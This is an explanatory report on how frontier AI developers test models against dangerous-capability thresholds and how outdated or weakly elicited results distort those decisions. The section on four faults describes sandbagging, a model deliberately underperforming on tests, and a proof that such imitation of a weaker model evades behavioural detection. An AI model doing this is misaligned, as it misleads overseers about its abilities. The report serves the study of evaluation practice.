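# Stale and Biased Evaluation Results in AI Risk Threshold Decisions

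## What capability thresholds are and how test results go wrong

Developers of the most capable AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Many of these companies have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. After testing, the company gives the model a risk classification. OpenAI's framework uses the levels High and Critical. Anthropic has used AI Safety Levels, of which ASL-3 covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, lists twelve such frameworks and describes them as covering similar risks but differing a good deal in their thresholds and enforceability.

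A classification depends on test results, and the people who rely on those results may know that some are poor. The testers may have used an earlier version of the model than the one on sale, or given it clumsy instructions and no tools. From 2024 to 2026, developers and outside evaluators repeatedly had to decide whether such a result could still support a claim that a model was below a threshold, and what to do if it could not.

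### From a threat to a safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of its members' practices, describes how a developer gets from identifying a threat to choosing safeguards. Suppose the threat is a biological attack by novices, and the developer sets its threshold at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. The developer asks specialists what prevents such an attack today, and they answer that novices lack practical laboratory skills. The Forum calls this kind of obstacle a bottleneck. Nobody can safely test weapon-making itself, so the developer uses a proxy, such as a set of questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and also gives the questions to trained virologists for comparison. The virologists average 40 per cent (the figures here are invented)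 and the model scores 25. Because the model did clearly worse than the virologists, the developer concludes that the bottleneck remains and the model is below the threshold. This kind of argument is called a rule-out. If the model had scored 45, the developer would have run a more realistic test or moved straight to safeguards, such as tighter security, limits on access and real-time monitoring.

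Only the score in this chain is measured, and the rest is judgement. The rule-out assumes, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, that the risk becomes unacceptable only when a novice using the model performs close to expert level. It also assumes that written answers reflect practical ability in the lab. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. That result does not show whether anyone could have carried out the protocols. Musheno also points out that the same model creates very different risks when used by a novice, a trained expert or a state programme, so a threshold has to specify an actor as well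 as a skill.

Developers do not run the expensive tests on every model. If a new model scores below an older one that the developer has already judged safe, that comparison may be enough to judge the new model safe too. But any error in the older model's result then carries over to the new judgement. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer runs bottleneck tests like the one above, and then perhaps simulations in which novices work through a long stretch of a scenario with and without the model.

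Companies could have tied their safeguards to something else, such as the amount of computation used in training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) favors capabilities because they are more directly linked to hazards than computation is, and because they are currently easier to measure than risk is to quantify. The brief acknowledges that capabilities alone may miss how people will use a system after its release. Capabilities are also hard to measure, mostly because a model's score depends on how the tester uses the model.

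### Elicitation

Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance on a test through prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods. The simplest is prompting, such as telling the model to break a problem into parts. A scaffold is software around the model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps, such as running a command, reading the result and trying something else. Testers can also let the model make several attempts and keep the best one, or have several copies of it criticise one another's work.

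Fine-tuning changes the model itself through extra training on tasks like those in the test. Testers often also use a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. The Frontier Model Forum explains that even attackers with few resources can get around a released model's refusals, so a test that counts refusals as inability would miss capabilities those attackers could use.

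Users and developers can still apply many of these methods after a model's release. A post-training enhancement is any such improvement made after the main training, whether by fine-tuning, better tools or more computation per answer. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the score it would get with better elicitation. If a better prompt and a search tool would have raised the model's score in the virology example from 25 to 38 per cent, the gap is 13 points, and the model would have scored almost as well as the virologists. According to research cited by the AI Security Institute, the gains from elicitation are equivalent to those from five to twenty times more training computation.

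The computing budget a test allows can considerably change a model's score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for leading models given much larger budgets than published tests normally allow. Budgets were counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, though the gains varied widely. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that evaluators already run with generous budgets, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. In a set of hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed budget that was adequate for last year's model may understate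 what this year's can do. The team used deliberately simple methods and describes its results as a lower bound. However, the results may overstate the gains on tasks where feedback is slow, because in the hacking exercises and half of the other runs the model learned whether each answer was right. An attacker on a computer network usually gets such feedback too, but someone culturing a virus may wait weeks for it.

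*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that a threshold with no specified computing budget is implicitly permissive, because a model can stay under it at a small budget and cross it at a larger one.

### Why a score is a minimum

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. If the test is sound, a success proves the ability, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester prompted it badly or stopped too soon. Failures can also be due to chance. If a model fails all ten attempts at a long hacking exercise, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate still runs from zero to about 31 per cent. That interval doesn't account for the possibility that a better scaffold would raise the success rate.

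*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead proposes a rule based on successes. Extra scrutiny would begin once the lower end of the same interval rose above zero on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack. No model from before 2026 had completed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. One success is enough to raise the lower end above zero, so a single lucky run would still trigger the extra scrutiny, even though the proposal uses the interval to prevent this.

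Ruling out a dangerous capability requires an upper bound on what the model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by Joshua Clymer, defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on how high a model will score on some measure of harm in a particular setting. A test result gives only a lower bound, so the tester has to justify an estimate of how much higher the model could score. Clymer calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

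### Four faults

Four faults can spoil that argument. They differ in which way they push the score and in whether another test would put things right.

The model may have changed since the test. Thorough tests take time, so developers may start them before training has finished and then release a later checkpoint (a saved version of the model) than the one they tested. More training usually makes a model more capable, so the old score is too low, although training that adds refusals can make the old score too high. Testing the released version avoids this problem. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are trying to save time by testing a nearby checkpoint and using automated measures to confirm that little has changed since, but that these techniques are not yet reliable. Checkpoints with the same name can differ in important ways. The AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints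 of Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer one became the first model to complete both of the Institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish.

Elicitation methods may have improved while the model stayed the same. For example, a better scaffold written months after launch can let the model do something it couldn't do in the original tests. This kind of error can only make the old score too low. Retesting with the new methods corrects it until the methods improve again. Clymer adds that the usefulness of retesting depends on who holds the model. While the model stays on the developer's own secure servers, the developer can retest it as methods advance and respond to a bad result. Once anyone can download the model, a retest may still reveal a problem, but the developer can no longer withdraw the copies.

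The test itself may be faulty or too easy. Errors in the marking key and tasks that no one could complete as written lower scores, while questions that leaked into the model's training data raise them. Once the best models score close to full marks, even a sound test can't measure how far their abilities extend beyond it, or be used to rule out that any of them has reached the threshold. Rerunning the test fixes neither problem, so the developer has to repair it or find a harder one, and harder ones are scarce. In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, called this shortage the "evals gap". It said that too few good evaluations exist for the decisions that depend on them, and it expected the gap to widen without a much larger effort because more capable models need more tests and more complex ones.

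Finally, the model may have held back, which makes the score too low. If it refused the tasks because of its safety training, retesting with a helpful-only version solves the problem. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is harder to deal with because the model can do it again on the next test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) offers a proof that nobody who sees only behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. The proof treats the tester and the model as two observers, each able to tell some inputs apart and not others. A model that draws every distinction the tester draws, plus others, can ignore the extra ones and answer exactly as a weaker model would. But a model cannot fake the ability to tell two inputs apart, so tests can expose distinctions it is unable to draw but not extra ones it hides. The proof assumes that the model can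 produce the imitation, and a real model might do it badly. Mahran concludes that any safety argument that relies on behaviour alone to show that a model lacks an ability must assume the model's cooperation.

### Standing in for the user, or for the model

Clymer distinguishes two uses of elicitation. One is human-bounding elicitation, in which a red team (testers who play the attacker) stands in for the people who might misuse the model. The bound holds if the team is at least as capable as those people, which depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill. In Clymer's hypothetical example, a team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the likely attackers, who are lone-wolf terrorists, and its members are probably more skilled. When researchers publish a better scaffold, both sides can read about it, so the team keeps up as long as it tests the model again.

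Generalisation-bounding elicitation addresses the risk that something in real use will bring out dangerous behaviour that the model did not show in testing. The developer replaces the untrusted model with a version that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could. Comparing skills cannot establish whether the substitute behaves badly enough. One approach is to prompt a helpful-only model and argue that its training has already removed most habits of underperformance. Clymer finds this argument plausible for a general aversion to harmful tasks, which would have shown up during that training, but less plausible for sandbagging, which a model might confine to the few tests that matter most. The other approach is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This works only if the model also underperforms on the training examples and the training penalises it for doing so. The training may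 not penalise underperformance if the model is better at the task than the people who grade or demonstrate it.

A repeat test by skilled people with newer tools therefore updates the human bound, but it provides much less evidence about behaviour that the model shows only in real use.

### Stale about one model, or about the best models

A result is stale when the model version, elicitation method or test behind it no longer matches what the decision is about, which may be one model or what the best models can do. A score from 2024 may still accurately measure a 2024 model but mislead someone who wants to know what AI can do in 2026. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) similarly separates historical measurement from current inference, noting that a 500-day-old study may still be authoritative about what it examined, while a 20-day-old benchmark may already mislead if it omits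 how the testers ran the model.

Academic papers often make it easy to mistake results from older models for evidence about the best current ones. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) collected 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and, where possible, compared the models tested with the best one available at the time, using an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper lagged by 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the lag was growing by about 4 points a year. These figures rely on estimated dates, since fewer than a fifth of the papers report when testing took place. Among the 746 papers that do, and whose models have a score on the index, the median lag was only 3.52 points. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" as a whole. In medicine, *The widening evaluation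 gap in medical large language model research* (2026) finds that the average gap between the release of a study's newest model and the study's publication rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026.

Retesting the old model doesn't fix this second kind of staleness. Someone has to test the newer model or limit the claim to the older one. A threshold decision usually concerns a single named model, but it can still rely on old evidence. For instance, a developer might cite a slow and expensive study with human volunteers that used models since replaced by better ones.

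### Four responses

Developers and evaluators who doubt a result have responded in four ways, sometimes combining them. One is to test again, using the released version, better elicitation or a different test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may decide in advance when to reassess, based on how fast techniques are likely to improve. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying AI systems require reassessment after any material change in a model's performance.

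Developers can add a safety margin, a gap they require between a measured result and a threshold to allow for error and later improvement. In the virology example, where the virologists average 40 per cent, the developer might rule out the capability only if the model scores below 20 per cent. The model's score of 25 per cent would then be too high to rule it out.

A third option is precautionary classification, which treats a model as above a threshold because nobody could show that it was below. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers applied heightened safeguards on this basis in 2025, when new models triggered early-warning alerts or when further testing might have shown that the models had crossed a threshold.

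Or they can keep the classification and add a caveat. The model with the 25 per cent result stays below the threshold, and they note in its documentation that the true figure may be higher because the testers used an earlier version or only modest elicitation.

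## METR's 2024 study of how much better elicitation adds

A developer that adds a safety margin to a test result has to decide how large to make it. In March 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models can act on their own, published an experiment that gave rough estimates of how much a modest effort at post-training enhancement could add to a score. METR had proposed a protocol in which evaluators add a margin for enhancements that the developer might make before the next round of testing, or that outsiders might make after stealing the model.

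### The experiment

METR built a series of agents (an agent is a model plus the scaffold that lets it act) on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and ran them on 195 tasks in 12 families. The tasks included repairing a broken server, cloning a simple web game and answering difficult science questions with web access. Some came from public benchmarks, including GAIA, a set of assistant tasks involving browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60 per cent of the weight, more than METR wanted. The suite did not focus on dangerous abilities, and METR only hoped that gains on it would be a rough guide to gains on tests that did.

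Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so a larger budget would probably not have helped these agents.

The simplest agent could only run shell commands and Python code. METR next switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools, and then added browsing, file editing, image input and tools for structured reasoning. The most elaborate agent proposed eight actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. METR made the reward model by fine-tuning the same language model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

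With the simplest scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded on 5±2 per cent of the tasks before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30±6 per cent. METR gives the difference as 26 points, calculated before rounding, which is about as much as it gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. METR's own tools and reward model raised the success rate to 38±6 per cent, but this further gain of 8 points was not statistically significant.

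METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and use tools before testing it. It also took the small second gain as some evidence that a competently fine-tuned model would be hard to make much more capable. That evidence was weak, because the error bars were so wide that the true gain could have been zero or about twice the measured gain. METR called the results inconclusive and expected "substantial headroom to remain".

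A poor scaffold could also lower performance. METR tried two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct (which alternates between reasoning and acting), and both did noticeably worse than METR's own simplest agent with the same model. An evaluator who used either one would have underestimated GPT-4 even after OpenAI's training.

METR gave reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks it expected to be usefully difficult for these agents, and it kept some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one of their tasks. This selection exaggerates the differences between agents of roughly that ability. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so part of the 26-point gain may reflect a weak baseline.

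Other weaknesses lowered the estimates, and most of them affect the 8 points, the figure a developer with a finished model would want to use. OpenAI had probably already trained GPT-4 for tasks like METR's. Dangerous tasks might differ more from what it was trained on, which would leave more room for easy improvement. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public interface. Someone with the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) could do more, as OpenAI later did when it tested its downloadable gpt-oss. METR also left out obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

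### Deciding which failures count

METR (2024) published elicitation guidelines alongside the experiment. They were meant to let evaluators produce a score that reflects what a model could do with moderate further effort, without first making all of that effort.

The evaluators divide their tasks into a development set, on which they may improve the agent freely, and a test set reserved for the final score. They give the model the best scaffold available and at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. Then they run it on the development tasks, read what it did, and sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them.

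METR calls a failure spurious if a little training data, a better prompt or a bug fix would remove it on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, a prompt that accidentally cuts off the instructions, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot such a failure, and it should recur in the same direction. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR places tradeoffs between these two categories, where a fix would help on one task but might do harm on others. For instance, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but an instruction to hurry could make it careless on other tasks.

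Before running the test set, the evaluators keep improving the agent until they have dealt with all the spurious failures and either every other major type of failure or the five most important ones. If spurious failures appear on the test set, they fix them and run the task again, help the agent past the obstacle, or count the run as a success. They leave real failures in the score. They may treat tradeoffs as spurious or real, but they must make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the development set before counting them as real failures.

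This sorting can change a score substantially. In an invented example, a model completes 6 of 20 test tasks (30 per cent), and two of its failures are refusals and one is due to a broken tool. If the evaluators count all three as successes, the score rises to 45 per cent. Fixing the problems and rerunning the tasks might raise the score by less, because a model that stops refusing may still get the answer wrong.

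The sorting depends on judgement, and a developer that hopes for a low score has a reason to call a failure real. METR therefore suggests that an outsider read the transcripts and check the explanation for each failure. The evaluators should not lower the total by excluding or repeating runs, and METR would treat a significant drop after such changes as evidence of gaming. Poor results on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Much better results on the development set than on the test set suggest that the evaluators have overfitted the agent to the development tasks.

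At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score. The evaluators don't have to promise that this team will fail, because a team that tries a hundred ideas may find one that works.

METR described the guidelines as reasoned guesses. It had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way or checked that failures fall naturally into its categories. In its *Autonomy Evals Guide*, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this much elicitation within a month, although correcting failures during the final test might take a lot of labour.

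### Compute-equivalent gain

An improvement of 8 points on METR's tasks need not mean 8 points on a virology test, so a margin measured on one test can't simply be moved to another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training computation as a common unit. Take a model that its developer trained with an amount of computation C, and record its score. Add the enhancement and record the new score. Then estimate C′, the amount of training computation that would have produced the new score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two:

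compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 therefore means that the enhancement helped as much on that test as training with five times the computation.

In one example, a version of GPT-3 writes 100 solutions to a maths problem and a second model, the verifier, picks the one it rates highest. A version with 6 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) and a verifier beat a version with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger version took about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain is more than 26. Another example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user shows the model worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. On two sets of maths problems, this improved the results of a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters would have, a gain of about 9.

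Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some were above 20. The fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. The AI Security Institute (AISI) cites a similar range of 5 to 20, but many of the survey's estimates are lower bounds and 20 is not a ceiling.

The individual figures are rough. The team ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reasons to pick benchmarks on which their methods did well. Google also trained the largest PaLM too little for its size, which makes the gain from chain-of-thought prompting look bigger, and the team found smaller gains when it used data from newer models. The metric is also unreliable on tests where extra training barely helps, because even a modest improvement then corresponds to an enormous amount of computation. For one question-answering test, the team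 had data from only two models, which differed by 15 points in score and about tenfold in training computation. An elaborate scaffold called LATS scored 39 points higher than ReAct. If every tenfold increase in computation adds 15 points, matching that improvement takes 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the computation. The team calls this estimate very uncertain.

Combining several enhancements probably yields a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains, but Davidson and colleagues had too little data to estimate how much smaller. They still recommended a safety margin, and Google DeepMind and the European Union later included margins in their own rules.

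### A margin worked through

Take an invented case in which a developer sets a threshold of 40 per cent on some test and its model scores 30 per cent. Adding a margin of 8 points, from METR's experiment, raises the score to 38 per cent, which is still below the threshold, while adding the experiment's 26-point margin raises it to 56 per cent, which is above.

The choice between the two margins depends on how well the testers had prepared the model. The 26 points measure how much OpenAI's training improved a raw model, and the 8 points measure how much METR then added to a finished one. A developer that tested its finished model with decent tools can argue for the smaller margin. A developer that tested an early version with no training in following instructions can't, and even 26 points might be wrong for that version, since METR's raw model started from 5 per cent, not 30.

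Suppose the score of 30 per cent has the same error bars as METR's, ±6 points. The true figure before any margin could be from 24 to 36 per cent, and a margin of 8 points raises this to 32 to 44 per cent, a range that includes the threshold. The margin is uncertain too. METR published no interval for its 8 points, but if the errors in the two scores behind it were independent, they would combine to √(6² + 6²), or about ±8.5 points. The same calculation gives about ±6.3 for the 26 points. The true intervals may be narrower, because METR's agents all attempted the same tasks.

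| Margin | Adjusted score | Range, counting error in the score | Range, counting error in the margin as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 38% | 32–44% | 28–48% |
| 26 points | 56% | 50–62% | 47–65% |

With the larger margin, the model is above the threshold whichever errors the developer counts. With the smaller margin, the developer can no longer rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

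Under the protocol METR (2024) proposed, if a developer's safety argument requires 95 per cent confidence that a model is below a threshold, and the 95 per cent interval includes the threshold, the developer must either rerun the tasks until the interval falls below it or treat the model as above the threshold. The developer must also correct for having stopped as soon as the result looked good. Rerunning may not be enough, because METR calculated its error bars by resampling tasks. They therefore partly reflect which tasks were in the set, and only a larger set would reduce that part. With error bars of ±6 and a margin of 8, the model in the example would have needed to score below 26 per cent.

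A developer could also estimate the added points from a compute-equivalent gain, if it knew how scores on its test rise with training compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, an enhancement with a gain of 5 would add 15 × log₁₀ 5, or about 10.5 points, which would put the model just over the threshold. A gain of 20 would add about 19.5 points.

### Whether the gains are still small

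METR tentatively found that better elicitation adds little after competent fine-tuning, but this has not held generally. On some tests, better scaffolds have since added 20 to 30 points to the scores of models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions and use tools. Larger token budgets have greatly improved results on hacking tasks, but on several other tests the gains are still a point or two.

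*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared scaffolds on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 per cent with the team's simple scaffold and 62.2 per cent with the best public scaffold known to use the same model. Such scaffolds often have separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again, and they usually use more computation. Some of the 29-point difference therefore comes from knowledge of this benchmark and wouldn't carry over to another task. However, an attacker could build a scaffold around a particular attack in the same way.

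Entries on public leaderboards differ in many ways at once. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five recent models with three scaffolds each on the same GAIA questions, after registering predictions. The gap between the best and worst scaffold reached 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Among the three Anthropic models, the most capable gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds.

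The 28-point figure excludes runs that failed because of a software defect, and falls to 14 if those runs count as wrong answers. One of the three scaffolds also had a different web tool, and Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money. A model that plans in its own reasoning might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan.

METR's engineers improved their agents by hand, over about a year. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds for a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. As the researchers had Opus reason more, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 71 to 86 per cent. Some of this gain may come from knowledge that Opus wrote into the scaffolds, so the result does not show that GPT-5.4-mini had the ability all along. But it does suggest that an attacker with access to a strong model might not need METR's engineering skill.

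Scaffolds matter less where a model already scores near the top. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tested one version of its own model with three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the results fell within a narrow range. Higher reasoning settings made the model write more in every coding test but were only loosely related to its success. However, accuracy rose smoothly with reasoning effort on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and code.

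A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* offers a reason why METR might still be partly right. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on practice tasks, and this should already bring out most of what the model can do on similar tasks. The commenter's best guess is that the elicitation gap has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. The argument applies only to tasks and token budgets like those used in training, so gains could still be larger on messier tasks, which probably include many dangerous ones, and at larger budgets.

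METR's experiment could not have revealed gains from larger budgets, because GPT-4's success rate had levelled off by 500,000 tokens. Recent models keep improving far beyond that. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with the security company Irregular in which models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised their score by roughly the same amount. In simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. This improvement required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

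In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of the longest hacking tasks on which the best models succeed 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend over the previous year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. A margin based on last year's models and a small budget would therefore probably be too small for this year's models.

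AISI still uses the smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens for some published figures. It explained in May 2026 that without this limit, the models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. It acknowledges that the limit and its simple scaffold understate what the models can do. The figures are useful for comparing models, but they would be a poor basis for a rule-out.

The measured benefit of a larger token budget also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on two software tests, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25 per cent. McFadyen and colleagues found much smaller gains, 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.3 points on TerminalBench, because they started from the most generous budgets in common use, about 16 million and 7 million tokens respectively. A developer that already tests with a large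 budget on these tasks needs little extra margin to account for larger budgets. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit more than one answer raised its score on all five benchmarks where they tested this. The gains ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. METR's tasks had not allowed a second submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not. McFadyen and colleagues scored the model on its best answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one. A user without an answer key could not always identify the best answer, so the gains in practice may be smaller.

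Even with a budget of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts at hacking tasks cost about 10 dollars each on average and never more than 60. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That 25-point increase would be about as large as the one METR measured from all of OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, and three times the margin implied by METR's work on the finished model. To find out when a budget is large enough, AISI is developing a way to check whether increasing it still lets a model solve harder tasks.

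## Anthropic's 2024 evaluations that lacked basic elicitation

In October 2024 Anthropic published its first review of how well it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its capability thresholds and testing schedule. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls in its log of policy changes. Some evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting". The most recent round of tests had finished three days late. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for. It had also changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update.

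Anthropic judged that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It reported no repeat tests and kept its models at ASL-2.

### What the tests left out

In best-of-N sampling, the tester keeps the best of N answers to the same question. If the model succeeds on 10 per cent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. In chain-of-thought prompting, the tester asks the model to reason step by step before answering.

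Neither technique was new or difficult. Davidson and colleagues had reported large gains from both on maths problems the year before. Any customer could ask Claude to reason step by step or ask it the same question ten times, so Anthropic's testers had done less on these points than an ordinary user could. Anthropic did not name the evaluations concerned.

The omission also matters for the sixfold buffer. In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) measured progress in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra training computation. It aimed for its tests to give a warning when a model reached one-sixth of the dangerous level, and it promised to test again after every fourfold rise. If the tests work as intended, a model just below the warning level can grow fourfold before the next test, which takes it to just under two-thirds of the dangerous level.

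Weak elicitation delays the warning. If the missing techniques have a compute-equivalent gain of g, the tests give a warning only at gT/6, and the model can reach 4gT/6 before the next test, which is above the dangerous level, T, whenever g is more than 1.5. With a gain of 5, the model could be at more than three times T by the next test. This is a worst case, and gains on maths problems may not carry over to dangerous tasks. For a model at T/100, a gain of 5 would make no difference, because better elicitation would only raise its performance to that of a model at T/20, still well short of the warning line. Whether the omission mattered therefore depends on how far Anthropic's models were from the thresholds.

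### The evidence for a low risk

The October disclosure contains no scores and no estimate of the elicitation gap. Anthropic wrote that an internal report described the limitations. It said it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" in place of the missing buffer, and that this was acceptable while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote in the blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that he did not believe Anthropic's statement that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own evaluations, replied in the comments that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. This differs from the official claim and is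 a better defence of the classification. Stein-Perlman had already accepted that the models were unlikely to cross the thresholds.

Neither of them gave figures, and the one public estimate from that year is less reassuring. For its May 2024 evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic asked its teams how likely the model was to reach its warning lines with three more months of elicitation work and no further pretraining. They informally estimated the chance at about 30 per cent for autonomy, the same for at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5 per cent for cyberattacks. An employee who contributed to the estimates cautioned against reading much confidence into them, partly because the next round might use different warning lines.

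The warning lines were deliberately set lower than the thresholds, so a model could be close to a warning line and still far from a threshold. The estimates therefore do not contradict the stress-testing team member. But they show that Anthropic's own staff thought elicitation could plausibly change a test's outcome within one testing interval, and repeating some tests with the two missing techniques would have been an easy way to find out. The judgement that the thresholds were far away was probably right, but outsiders had to take it on trust.

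### Three months or six

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new evaluation after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic concluded that the three-month interval encouraged teams to rush elicitation, and that the three extra days had allowed them to produce better evaluations. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months.

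| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Test after every fourfold rise in effective compute | Full assessment after a fourfold rise since the last one |
| Elicitation | Test every three months | Full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements |
| Room for later improvement | Sixfold buffer in effective compute | Informal forecasts of gains before the next round |

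Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, either event triggered a full assessment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order one early. Both triggers were necessary because Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the main phase of training, so a better scaffold written afterward would not change the figure.

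Anthropic measured elicitation improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for estimating their effect more precisely. Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain is too rough for this purpose. Using calendar time avoids such estimates but assumes that improvements arrive at a fairly steady rate. If researchers published an important technique a week after an assessment, almost six months could pass before the next assessment, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer intervened. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept both triggers and the same explanation. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

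The two versions also apply their deadlines differently. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post read version 1.0 as requiring each round to finish within three months of the last, which is awkward for a team that doesn't know how long its tests will take. Under version 2.0, an assessment becomes due after six months, and Anthropic aimed to finish it within about a month, so a decision could rest on a result about seven months old. Stein-Perlman also objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due.

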